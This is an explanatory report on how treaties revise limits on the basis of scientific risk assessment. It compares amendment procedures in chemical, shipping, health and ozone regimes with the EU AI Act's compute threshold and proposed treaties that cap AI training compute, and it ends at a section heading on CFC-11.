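# Scientific Risk Assessment and the Revision of International AI Rules

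## Treaty bodies, revisions and standards of evidence

In international regulation, scientific risk assessment is experts' judgment of how likely and how severe a harm is. Members of treaties on the ozone layer, toxic chemicals, narcotic drugs and whales draw on such assessments when they consider changing a limit or a list. Members of an agreement on artificial intelligence would need to do the same, probably more often, because any number written into it, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model, would describe technology that might be quite different two years later. As of October 2026, no treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, based on scientific assessments. There are published drafts, a European Union law and some expert panels, but most of the practical experience is in other fields, which have their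 own institutions and vocabulary.

### Who acts in a treaty system

A treaty body is an organ that a treaty creates to run it. The senior one is usually a conference of the parties, in which every member state has a seat. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, dates the model to the environmental agreements that followed the 1972 Stockholm conference on the human environment. Most of these conferences meet every year or two. Their powers vary by treaty and have tended to grow, and some conferences now make law.

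The Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Article VIII The Organization*, provides for all four of the bodies that recur in other regimes:

- The Conference of the States Parties includes every member, with one vote each, and meets annually.
- The Executive Council has 41 member states, which the Conference elects for two years. The treaty shares out the seats by region and reserves some, as a rule, for the states with the largest chemical industries.
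- The Technical Secretariat consists of a Director-General, inspectors and other staff. They may not take instructions from any government.
- The Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts. The Director-General picks them for their expertise, after consulting the member states, and they serve as individuals. They advise and have no vote.

The Conference is supposed to decide matters of substance by consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that nobody formally objects. If it can't, the chairman puts off the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring the sides together. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can pass the decision. Even a body that prefers consensus may therefore be able to fall back on a majority vote, and delegates bargain knowing roughly how that vote would go.

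### Amendments and technical revisions

An amendment changes the main text of a treaty and usually binds only the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept it through their own constitutional procedures. A technical revision changes a number, list, definition or annex through a faster process.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments* sets out one procedure for amendments and another for technical changes. For an amendment, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all member states must then vote in favour at the conference, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify. The result binds all members, including any that abstained or did not attend, which is unusual. For a technical change, a state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences. The Executive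 Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If it recommends adoption and no state objects in the following 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it. A single objection sends the proposal to the Conference, where the two-thirds rule applies. An uncontested change therefore takes about a year, perhaps a little more.

Whether a rule counts as technical depends partly on whether the drafters were willing to let it be changed through the faster amendment procedure. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies that procedure to every change to the list of chemicals, but excludes certain rules on confidentiality and on challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another. Fitzmaurice notes that annexes can contain heavily political content, including lists of prohibited substances.

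Shipping shows why states wanted a fast route. Under the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea (SOLAS), an amendment needed positive acceptance from two thirds of the parties. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, reports in *Conventions* that governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Under the 1974 version of the convention, a change to most of the technical annexes takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments made under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

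Tacit acceptance usually lets a state opt out of a revision by giving notice of its refusal in time, even if the revision goes ahead for everyone else. Fitzmaurice thinks that requiring states to act to stay out, when they previously had to act to join, makes law-making much more efficient, and adds that there may be considerable political pressure not to opt out. She also reports the objection that a government that misses the deadline is bound by default, which is more likely to happen to a country with a small diplomatic staff. After the first SOLAS amendments of 1981, Brazil told the IMO that it had difficulty complying and submitted its own timetable. Colombia said in 1986 that it could not afford to carry out an amendment on ship pollution.

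The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks that cross borders, let states opt out of amendments by rejecting them before a deadline, and this procedure has recently come under some strain. In 2022 the members cut the time for rejecting future amendments from eighteen months to ten. In 2024 they adopted a large package of amendments by consensus. The British government, in a statement to the UK Parliament, gave its deadline as 19 July 2025 and said it had decided to accept all of them. The United States, which had initiated the revision, sent in its rejection on 18 July, as New India Abroad reported in *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, counts eleven rejections. Seven of those states explained that they needed parliamentary approval first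 and would withdraw the rejection once they had it, which leads Burci to question whether the shorter period was wise. An opt-out saves time partly by cutting into the time that parliaments need. The 2024 consensus was also a poor guide to which states would accept the amendments a year later.

### Adaptability against consent

The fullest count of these arrangements comes from *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of 691 multilateral environmental agreements published by Cambridge University Press. Just under half of the agreements, 335, have their own rules for changing the text or annexes, with 491 distinct procedures between them. The survey sorts these procedures into four types, based mainly on whether one state can block a change for everyone and whether a state that opposes a change can avoid being bound by it.

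| Type | Who can stop a change | Whom the change binds | Share of procedures | Amendments per treaty, on average | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Any single party | All parties, all having consented | About 33% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Any single party, at adoption only | Parties that accept it | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | Only a large enough minority | Parties that accept it or do not opt out | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
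| Hard Majority | Only a large enough minority | All parties that stay in the treaty | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

Treaty amendment rules involve a trade-off between making treaties easy to change and keeping the old principle that a state takes on only the obligations it agrees to. States rarely give up the principle. More than half of the amendment procedures give every party a veto, and although new treaties include amendment rules far more often than they did in the 1950s, the mix of procedure types has hardly changed. When states allow a majority to adopt changes, they nearly always let the minority stay out of them.

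That compromise fragments the treaty. A treaty among six states can be treated as a set of mutual promises between fifteen pairs of states. If one state opts out of a revision, five pairs remain under the old rule. If two opt out, nine do, so a third of the members can keep most of the pairs under the old rule.

The voting rule alone does not explain the amendment counts in the table. Soft Majority procedures are especially common for annexes, and lists of species or substances need updating more often than statements of principle. Treaties of the Hard Veto type have also been amended slightly more often than those of the Soft Veto type, the opposite of what would be expected if only the voting rule mattered. The pattern for powerful states seems more relevant to AI. The survey finds that Hard Veto procedures are more likely when the United States or Russia is a party. China appears more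 often alongside Soft Majority rules, though partly because it tends to join large global treaties and skip small ones. These are correlations within environmental law, but they suggest that some of the states whose participation would matter most would be the hardest to persuade to accept a fast revision procedure.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

These procedures govern how a proposal advances but don't define what should persuade anyone to support it. Most regimes try to separate risk assessment, the scientific judgment of how likely and how severe a harm is, from the decision about what to do, which must also consider factors such as what a measure costs, who pays and what states will accept. The separation is appealing because toxicologists have no mandate to make policy and few diplomats can understand a toxicology study.

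Scientific assessment is hard to separate from value judgments because evidence about risk seldom settles a question, so whoever reports a finding has to judge when the evidence is good enough. Consider a hypothetical committee that must sort 100 chemicals, 10 of which are dangerous. If it calls a chemical dangerous only when several independent studies agree, it might catch 5 of the 10 and wrongly label 1 harmless chemical dangerous. If it accepts a single suggestive study, it might catch 9 and mislabel 20. More research could improve both results, but it would not settle which rule the committee should use today. That depends on how bad it is to leave a poison on the market compared with banning a useful product, which is a value judgment even if the committee doesn't notice making it. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

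Treaty bodies could more often ask scientists to report probabilities and let politicians choose the cut-off. This helps, but the probabilities still depend partly on value judgments about which studies to admit, how to apply results from rats to people, and when an estimate is firm enough to publish. And under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities, they have no agreed number to report.

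A treaty can have its political body set the standard of evidence and its experts judge whether a case meets it. Fitzmaurice describes an example from the Convention on Migratory Species, which gives its strictest protection to animals "in danger of extinction" in all or a significant part of their range. The conference of the parties later resolved that this meant "facing a very high risk of extinction in the wild". For guidance, it pointed to the findings of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses how threatened species are, or to the treaty's own Scientific Council. Two species were added to the list as a result. "Very high" still leaves the biologists room for judgment, but the states chose the wording, and they did so by resolution, without amending the treaty. Interpretation is thus another way to revise a treaty, and Fitzmaurice concedes that it is sometimes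 almost indistinguishable from amendment.

### Evidence standards, burden of proof and precaution

An evidence standard specifies what someone must show, and how firmly, before a body may make a decision. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Either can change without the other, though people often conflate them.

Suppose a tenant moves out, and the landlord finds a burn on the kitchen worktop and wants to keep the deposit. The landlord must show that the tenant more likely than not caused the burn. "More likely than not" is the standard of evidence, and the burden of proof is on the landlord. If nobody photographed the kitchen at the start of the lease, the landlord loses, even though the tenant may well have caused the burn. If the burden were on the tenant, the tenant would lose for lack of the same photograph. If the burden stayed with the landlord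 but the standard were near-certainty, the landlord might lose even with a decent set of photographs.

In a treaty, the burden of proof tends to fall on whoever wants a change, because the existing text stands until enough states agree to alter it. So when the evidence is weak, the existing limit stays in place, whether it is lax or strict. Drafters can change this by requiring less evidence to tighten a limit than to loosen it, or the reverse. They can also give a limit an expiry date, so that those who want to keep it have to make the case.

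The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to keep scientific uncertainty from delaying action. The usual reference is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992): "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

Under Principle 15, a government cannot justify delay in responding to a serious warning merely by pointing out that the science is incomplete. But somebody still has to find that a threat exists and is serious, and the principle does not specify how much evidence, between bare suspicion and full certainty, that finding requires. Nor does it address cases in which a limit is already in place and some states want to relax it. Two governments can therefore both endorse the principle and disagree completely about whether to act on a given report.

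### Five questions for every case

Regimes that look alike on paper can differ a great deal in how science gets into them, and the same five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who can ask for an assessment?
2. Who carries it out?
3. What finding does the treaty require before a change?
4. Who decides on the strength of that finding?
5. How can a state escape the result?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can propose a technical change, which the Director-General then evaluates. The member states decide, either by not objecting to the Council's recommendation or by voting in the Conference. Article XV has no opt-out for states that disagree with the decision. It requires the Council to check that a proposal is administrative or technical in nature, which is a legal test, but does not require a finding about how dangerous a chemical is. Any criteria for judging that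 danger have to come from elsewhere in the treaty.

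## How existing and proposed AI rules provide for their own revision

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI is a Council of Europe framework convention to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had not entered into force by September 2026, and it does not limit the capabilities of AI systems or the computation used to train them. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, have only held talks and made non-binding statements with each other. In November 2024, for instance, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The nearest working example of a numerical threshold that officials can revise is in European Union law. Treaties with caps exist only as drafts by private organisations and researchers.

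### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to a notice from the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members.

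Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article about an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay. One is that parliaments and ministries are slow. The other is that entry into force would start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention, monitor how states carry it out and gradually build shared expectations. Governments already get some credit for signing, and if the second reason is right, they are holding back partly because the Conference could later make their obligations more specific.

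Article 16 of the convention requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and how probable a harm is. Each state must also consider whether any uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. But there is no common assessment, and each government makes these judgments for itself. Two governments could probably reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either breaching the treaty.

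The convention also covers less than its reputation suggests. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a framework for the entire lifecycle of AI systems, but Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. Much of the work of training a frontier model would therefore fall outside the convention.

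Under Article 28 of the convention, a party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers (the Council of Europe's decision-making body) can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers must approve the text, which takes effect only after every party has accepted it. In the survey of environmental treaties, agreements that gave every party this kind of veto averaged less than one amendment each. The convention has no technical annex and no quicker procedure, though it may not need one yet, since it contains no numbers that would go out of date.

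### The EU AI Act's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

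A presumption settles who has to prove what. Under Article 52, a provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category. Below the threshold the Commission has to make the case. It can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

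- the number of parameters, meaning the adjustable values inside the model;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or a proxy such as cost or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
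- the number of registered end-users.

Annex XIII gives no weights or minimum score for these criteria, so the Commission considers them and uses its own judgment. A provider that disagrees with the Commission's decision can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Act also gives independent scientists a formal way to start the process. Under Article 90, a panel of experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give its facts and reasons. Suspicion is a low standard of evidence, but it seems sensible because an alert only prompts the Commission to consider an assessment and doesn't require it to designate the model or open an inquiry.

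Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold itself by delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts under powers delegated by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The new figure takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The Council needs a qualified majority to object. The procedure resembles the tacit acceptance used in shipping, except that no single government can opt out.

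*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, says the AI Office revises the threshold, but the Act gives that power to the Commission, of which the AI Office is a part. The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2025, when its guidelines for providers still used 10^25. The amendments to the Act that it proposed that November, mainly to postpone duties on high-risk systems, did not change the figure either.

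Unlike the drafts discussed below, the Act requires a finding before the threshold can be changed. The change must be necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This finding seems to be about technology rather than harm.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the computation threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more developers cross the threshold while the leaders move further ahead, which is a reason to raise it if the category is meant only for the most advanced models. Raising it could remove a model from the category because others had overtaken it, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

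The EU AI Act is a limited model for a treaty because EU states had already accepted a common legislature, executive and court before anyone proposed a compute threshold. Crossing the Act's threshold also only brings extra duties. States would probably insist more strongly on consenting to any change if training above the threshold were illegal.

### A draft that bans training above a number

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose exactly that. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and think that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft of November 2025 has the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards such systems, perhaps for decades. Articles II and IV set three limits:

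- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means further training of an existing model. This mainly concerns models that are older than the agreement.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Smaller runs would need no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They call their numbers best guesses and expect them to change.

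Under Article XIII, a Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, may require evaluations of models that developers have trained within the limits, and it chooses the methods. The results would help determine whether the thresholds and research restrictions need revising. Developers must hand over their training code and give supervised access to their data, which would give the Technical Body useful material for the evaluations.

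The tests would still be better evidence for tightening a limit than for relaxing it. The Technical Body can test models trained with 10^23 FLOP to find out whether they are more dangerous than expected. It is harder to establish whether a 10^25 FLOP run would be safe when nobody may carry one out. Some larger models from before the agreement would still exist, but developers would have built them with older methods.

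Under Article III, the Technical Body proposes changes through its Director-General, and each member of the Executive Council can veto them. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but after thirty days the change lapses unless the Council approves it.

Suppose that evaluators find that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can break into well-defended computer networks. That afternoon, the Director-General lowers the threshold for the ban from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The United States wants to keep the new limit, but China thinks the test was unrealistic, so the limit returns to 10^24 after thirty days. The draft doesn't settle whether the Director-General could then reissue the emergency change, or whether China could have vetoed the first one before the thirty days were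 up.

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, and it would provide that, since neither government could raise the ban's threshold to 10^25 alone. But a lasting reduction needs the same agreement. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is why the draft also restricts research on algorithms. If those restrictions worked imperfectly, an unchanged limit would allow more capable models every year, so a government that wanted looser rules could get them gradually by vetoing every reduction.

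The drafters could have treated the two directions differently, for example by letting an emergency reduction stand until both members agreed to lift it. That would give more power to the Director-General, whom both governments would have to trust, and might make either of them less willing to sign.

The veto also leaves exemptions as a fairly open route to looser rules. The Technical Body can authorise them for activities that the Director-General deems safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and these may include training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An exemption needs no vote and stands unless a Council member vetoes it. The draft has no test for what counts as safe.

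### Two votes or fifteen

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same three numbers and much of the same wording, but a different constitution.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
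| Lasting change to a threshold | Either Council member can veto it | Majority of the Council |
| Emergency change | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days |
| Exemption from the ban | Director-General's judgment, subject to veto | Two thirds of the Council |
| Amendment of the main text | Consensus of the Council | Acceptance by all parties |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

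With all fifteen members voting, eight could change the threshold even if the United States and China both objected. With ten present, the minimum for a valid vote, six would be enough. In the hacking model example, China could no longer restore the old limit by itself. But a majority could also raise the limit over the objections of the state most worried about the change. Scher and colleagues chose a small Council because they think power over the agreement has to reflect which countries lead in AI. The survey of environmental treaties is consistent with this view, since vetoes for every party were more common in agreements that included the United States or Russia.

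Under the majority version, exempting one type of training requires two thirds of the Council, but raising the threshold for everyone requires only a simple majority. Eight states that failed to get an exemption for medical models could, in theory, raise the general threshold instead.

Council members would also have different information when they vote. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Technical Body has to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, while other parties may get a summary of the test results. Under the proposal on the book's website, the agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. It may give governments a summary of its tests, and the Director-General can release details if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. So the fifteen governments might have to vote on a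 threshold without seeing the underlying results, which would make it hard for their own scientists to check the agency's advice.

Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and a single negative vote defeats the amendment. If the Council recommends a proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for technical changes, but there a change can still pass by a two-thirds vote if a party objects. In Scher and colleagues' version, the two Council members can amend the agreement for everyone, while the other parties can only make recommendations.

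Both drafts require an amendment to change the fundamental purpose of an article, but allow definitions and methods to be changed through the quicker process. Raising the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 looks like a technical revision, but raising it to 10^28 would defeat the treaty's purpose even if the text describing that purpose stayed the same. Neither draft specifies who decides whether a change is technical or requires an amendment.

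A state also cannot opt out of a revision it dislikes. It can withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it must give up or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips. After withdrawing, it can still face "protective actions", up to military strikes on its AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

More importantly, neither draft specifies what the evaluations must find before a threshold changes, though both name who decides and which tests supply the data. If a model trained within the limits completed a simulated attack on a power grid in three of ten attempts, one government could consider that ample reason to lower the limit, while another could want to see an attack on a real network first. The text allows both positions. The closest thing to a standard is a power to pause training runs that show "worrisome AI capabilities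 or behaviors", but neither draft defines "worrisome".

In the paper accompanying the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues mention several developments that might justify lifting the restrictions altogether: a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) with a track record of several years, an established consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. None of these is a condition in the draft agreement itself.

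### Other proposals and their review intervals

Among the other proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the lowest threshold is 10^21 FLOP, from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The highest starting point, from the campaign group PauseAI, is ten thousand times higher, at 10^25. The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. Tolga Bilge, for example, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others refer to "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of using numbers. Their wording wouldn't go out of date as algorithms improve, but the parties would have to agree on what it meant for each new generation of models.

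Most of these writers expect to revise their thresholds, but they disagree about how often. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who write about compute thresholds in regulation generally, suggest that revisions might be needed every couple of months. The three-year interval between conferences in the MIRI drafts looks long by comparison, since a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would compound to a factor of 27 in that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter, and their scheme lets the Technical Body propose changes between conferences.

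How often a rule is revised limits who can revise it. Even the faster procedures for chemical weapons and shipping take about a year or more. A threshold that changes every two months would need a standing body with delegated power, because governments could not consult their parliaments in time. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, a broad treaty whose parties add specific obligations later through separate agreements called protocols. They recommend listing the likely protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them. This approach may suit questions on which states are not ready to commit, but they would still have to negotiate each protocol.

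Scholefield and colleagues would have national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to count the operations. Any model above the threshold would have to undergo audits, and the institutes would need to be convinced that it posed no unacceptable risk. If they found that it did, states would have to make sure that its development stopped.

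This at least puts a finding into the treaty, and it places much of the burden of proof on the developer. Luca Righetti, by contrast, suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, which assumes that regulators have to prove danger. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, though they concede that nobody can yet supply it in full. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could ask developers to show that risks stay below quantified levels, and point to American nuclear regulation, whose goal is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

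Under the proposal, the institutes' finding determines whether a particular model may go ahead. The proposal sets no test for changing the threshold itself, and it doesn't specify what happens if the American and British institutes interpret the same evaluation differently. China's vote would raise a more basic problem, because when the proposal was written in early 2025, China had no official national institute, only five institutions that between them did similar work.

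## The Montreal Protocol: limits tightened after scheduled assessments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. Governments signed the treaty before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Within five years, governments had replaced a planned 50% cut in CFCs with an almost complete ban. They moved that quickly partly because the treaty requires scheduled expert assessments and lets the parties tighten a limit without ratifying the change.

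### Assessments on a timetable

*Article 6*, published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years from 1990 onwards, so no state has to ask for an assessment. The parties must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment and decide who sits on them and what they study. The panels then have a year to report. Assessments have sometimes come more often than required, with the first appearing in 1989 and the second in 1991.

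Under Article 6, the parties consider the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, but the article doesn't require any particular finding or set a standard for how strong the evidence must be before they change a limit. Some later chemicals treaties have written criteria for this.

The parties change the limits through Article 2(9). According to the treaty text published by Japan's industry ministry, METI, they may adjust the size and timing of cuts, or a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The Secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the parties meet to consider it. The parties try to reach consensus and, as a last resort, can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote. According to the paragraph reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the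 decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

In 1987 the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the big consumers a strong position. The London Amendment of 1990 (text published by the Ozone Secretariat) replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. If 150 parties voted and 110 of them were developing countries, those 110 could reach two thirds by themselves but would still need 21 of the other 40.

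A state that loses a vote on an adjustment can't opt out of it, which is rare among environmental agreements. It can only leave the treaty, with a year's notice. But the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how well an outvoted government would comply.

An adjustment can be very small. In 1995 the parties lowered the ceiling on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that harm ozone less than CFCs do. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replace the words "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for the ceiling, and cite the assessments under Article 6 as the basis for the change.

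The fast procedure covers only chemicals that the treaty already lists, and adding a new chemical requires an amendment. The London meeting of June 1990 used both routes, so their speeds can be fairly compared. The adjustments, which sped up the cuts to listed CFCs, entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added chemicals such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride, needed twenty ratifications. It entered into force in August 1992, but only for the states that had ratified it.

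### The three panels

Three panels divide the work. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers how much of each chemical the atmosphere contains, what is happening to ozone and when the ozone layer should recover. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel judges whether alternatives to a chemical exist, whether they work and what they cost. Technology and economics originally had separate panels, which the parties merged after the 1990 meeting, according to the archived page *Assessment Panels*. The merged panel also reports on alternatives every year, so the parties receive reports on alternatives more often than on the atmosphere.

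The first science panel consisted of internationally recognised atmospheric experts, according to the terms of reference that the Ozone Secretariat publishes. The panel reported its findings, and a working group of the parties combined them with the other reports and prepared the recommendations. Governments had to receive the combined report at least eight months before the London meeting, which left time for the six months' notice that a proposed adjustment requires.

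Careful assessment takes a long time. NOAA, the American government agency for the oceans and atmosphere, gives a timetable for the 2026 scientific assessment in which reviewers were still commenting on first drafts in late 2025. Cited papers had to be accepted for publication by 1 June 2026, and the full report was due on 31 December. Even the newest evidence would therefore be about seven months old on publication. That delay matters less for gases that last for decades than it would for AI models.

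### What governments knew when they acted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments set no international limits on CFCs over the next decade. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members mainly to doing research and exchanging information.

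Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. The standard models had not predicted this. Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine, but it was also plausible that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had created nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone.

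Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had reliably measured a global decline in ozone. Negotiators relied mainly on models, which projected that growing CFC emissions would thin the ozone layer worldwide over several decades. The treaty required developed countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 20% and later 50% below those levels. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

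The 1987 text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), also makes the last step, a 50% cut, automatic unless a two-thirds majority decides otherwise. Those who wanted to cancel the cut therefore had the burden of proof, and the limit would have tightened even if the next assessment had been inconclusive.

The best evidence about the Antarctic ozone hole came from a NASA research aircraft that flew into it from southern Chile in August and September 1987. It measured ozone and chlorine monoxide, a compound that forms when chlorine destroys ozone. In late August, chlorine monoxide inside the polar air was already very high, but most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September, ozone in the same air had fallen sharply, and it was low where chlorine monoxide was high, even over short distances. Winds alone could hardly explain that pattern. One of the flights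 with the clearest results took place on the day the protocol was signed, too late to influence it.

Evidence of ozone loss outside Antarctica came in March 1988 from the Ozone Trends Panel, a NASA-led group of more than 100 scientists. The panel had rechecked ground station and satellite records, partly because the satellite instruments had degraded. It found that average ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter. It attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to man-made chlorine but was more cautious about the northern losses, which it thought might be wholly or partly due to CFCs.

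The 1989 assessment added an argument for tighter limits that held whatever had caused the northern losses. Even if every country made the 50% cut, chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising, because CFCs last for decades and half the old emissions would still add chlorine faster than natural processes remove it. To close the Antarctic hole, chlorine had to return to its level in the early 1970s. That required a phase-out, which the parties agreed to in London in 1990. The 1991 assessment reported ozone losses outside the polar regions in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors, and the parties brought the deadline forward in Copenhagen in 1992.

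| Meeting | CFC limit for developed countries | Main evidence | What was still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels from mid-1998 | Models of chlorine chemistry | The cause of the Antarctic hole, and whether ozone was falling worldwide |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Antarctic flights, northern ozone records, projections of chlorine levels | How much of the northern loss CFCs had caused |
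| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Losses at middle latitudes in spring and summer | The exact chemistry of those losses, and how large they would become |

Governments had the weakest evidence when they took the first step, and they never had proof of the full worldwide harm they were trying to prevent. However, the sequence was not purely precautionary.

The first limit was modest, and stricter ones followed as the evidence improved. Acting early made sense because nobody can remove CFCs from the stratosphere. If governments had waited five years for better evidence, they could not have undone the emissions from those years.

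The standard for loosening a limit was much more explicit. In Copenhagen the parties agreed that a state could keep using a banned chemical only if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible alternative existed. The technology panel reviews each request and the parties decide. Asthma inhalers met this standard for years. The state requesting an exemption had to prove that it was justified. Each exemption covered a limited quantity for a limited time, so the general limit did not change.

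### CFC-11 and the value of independent measurements

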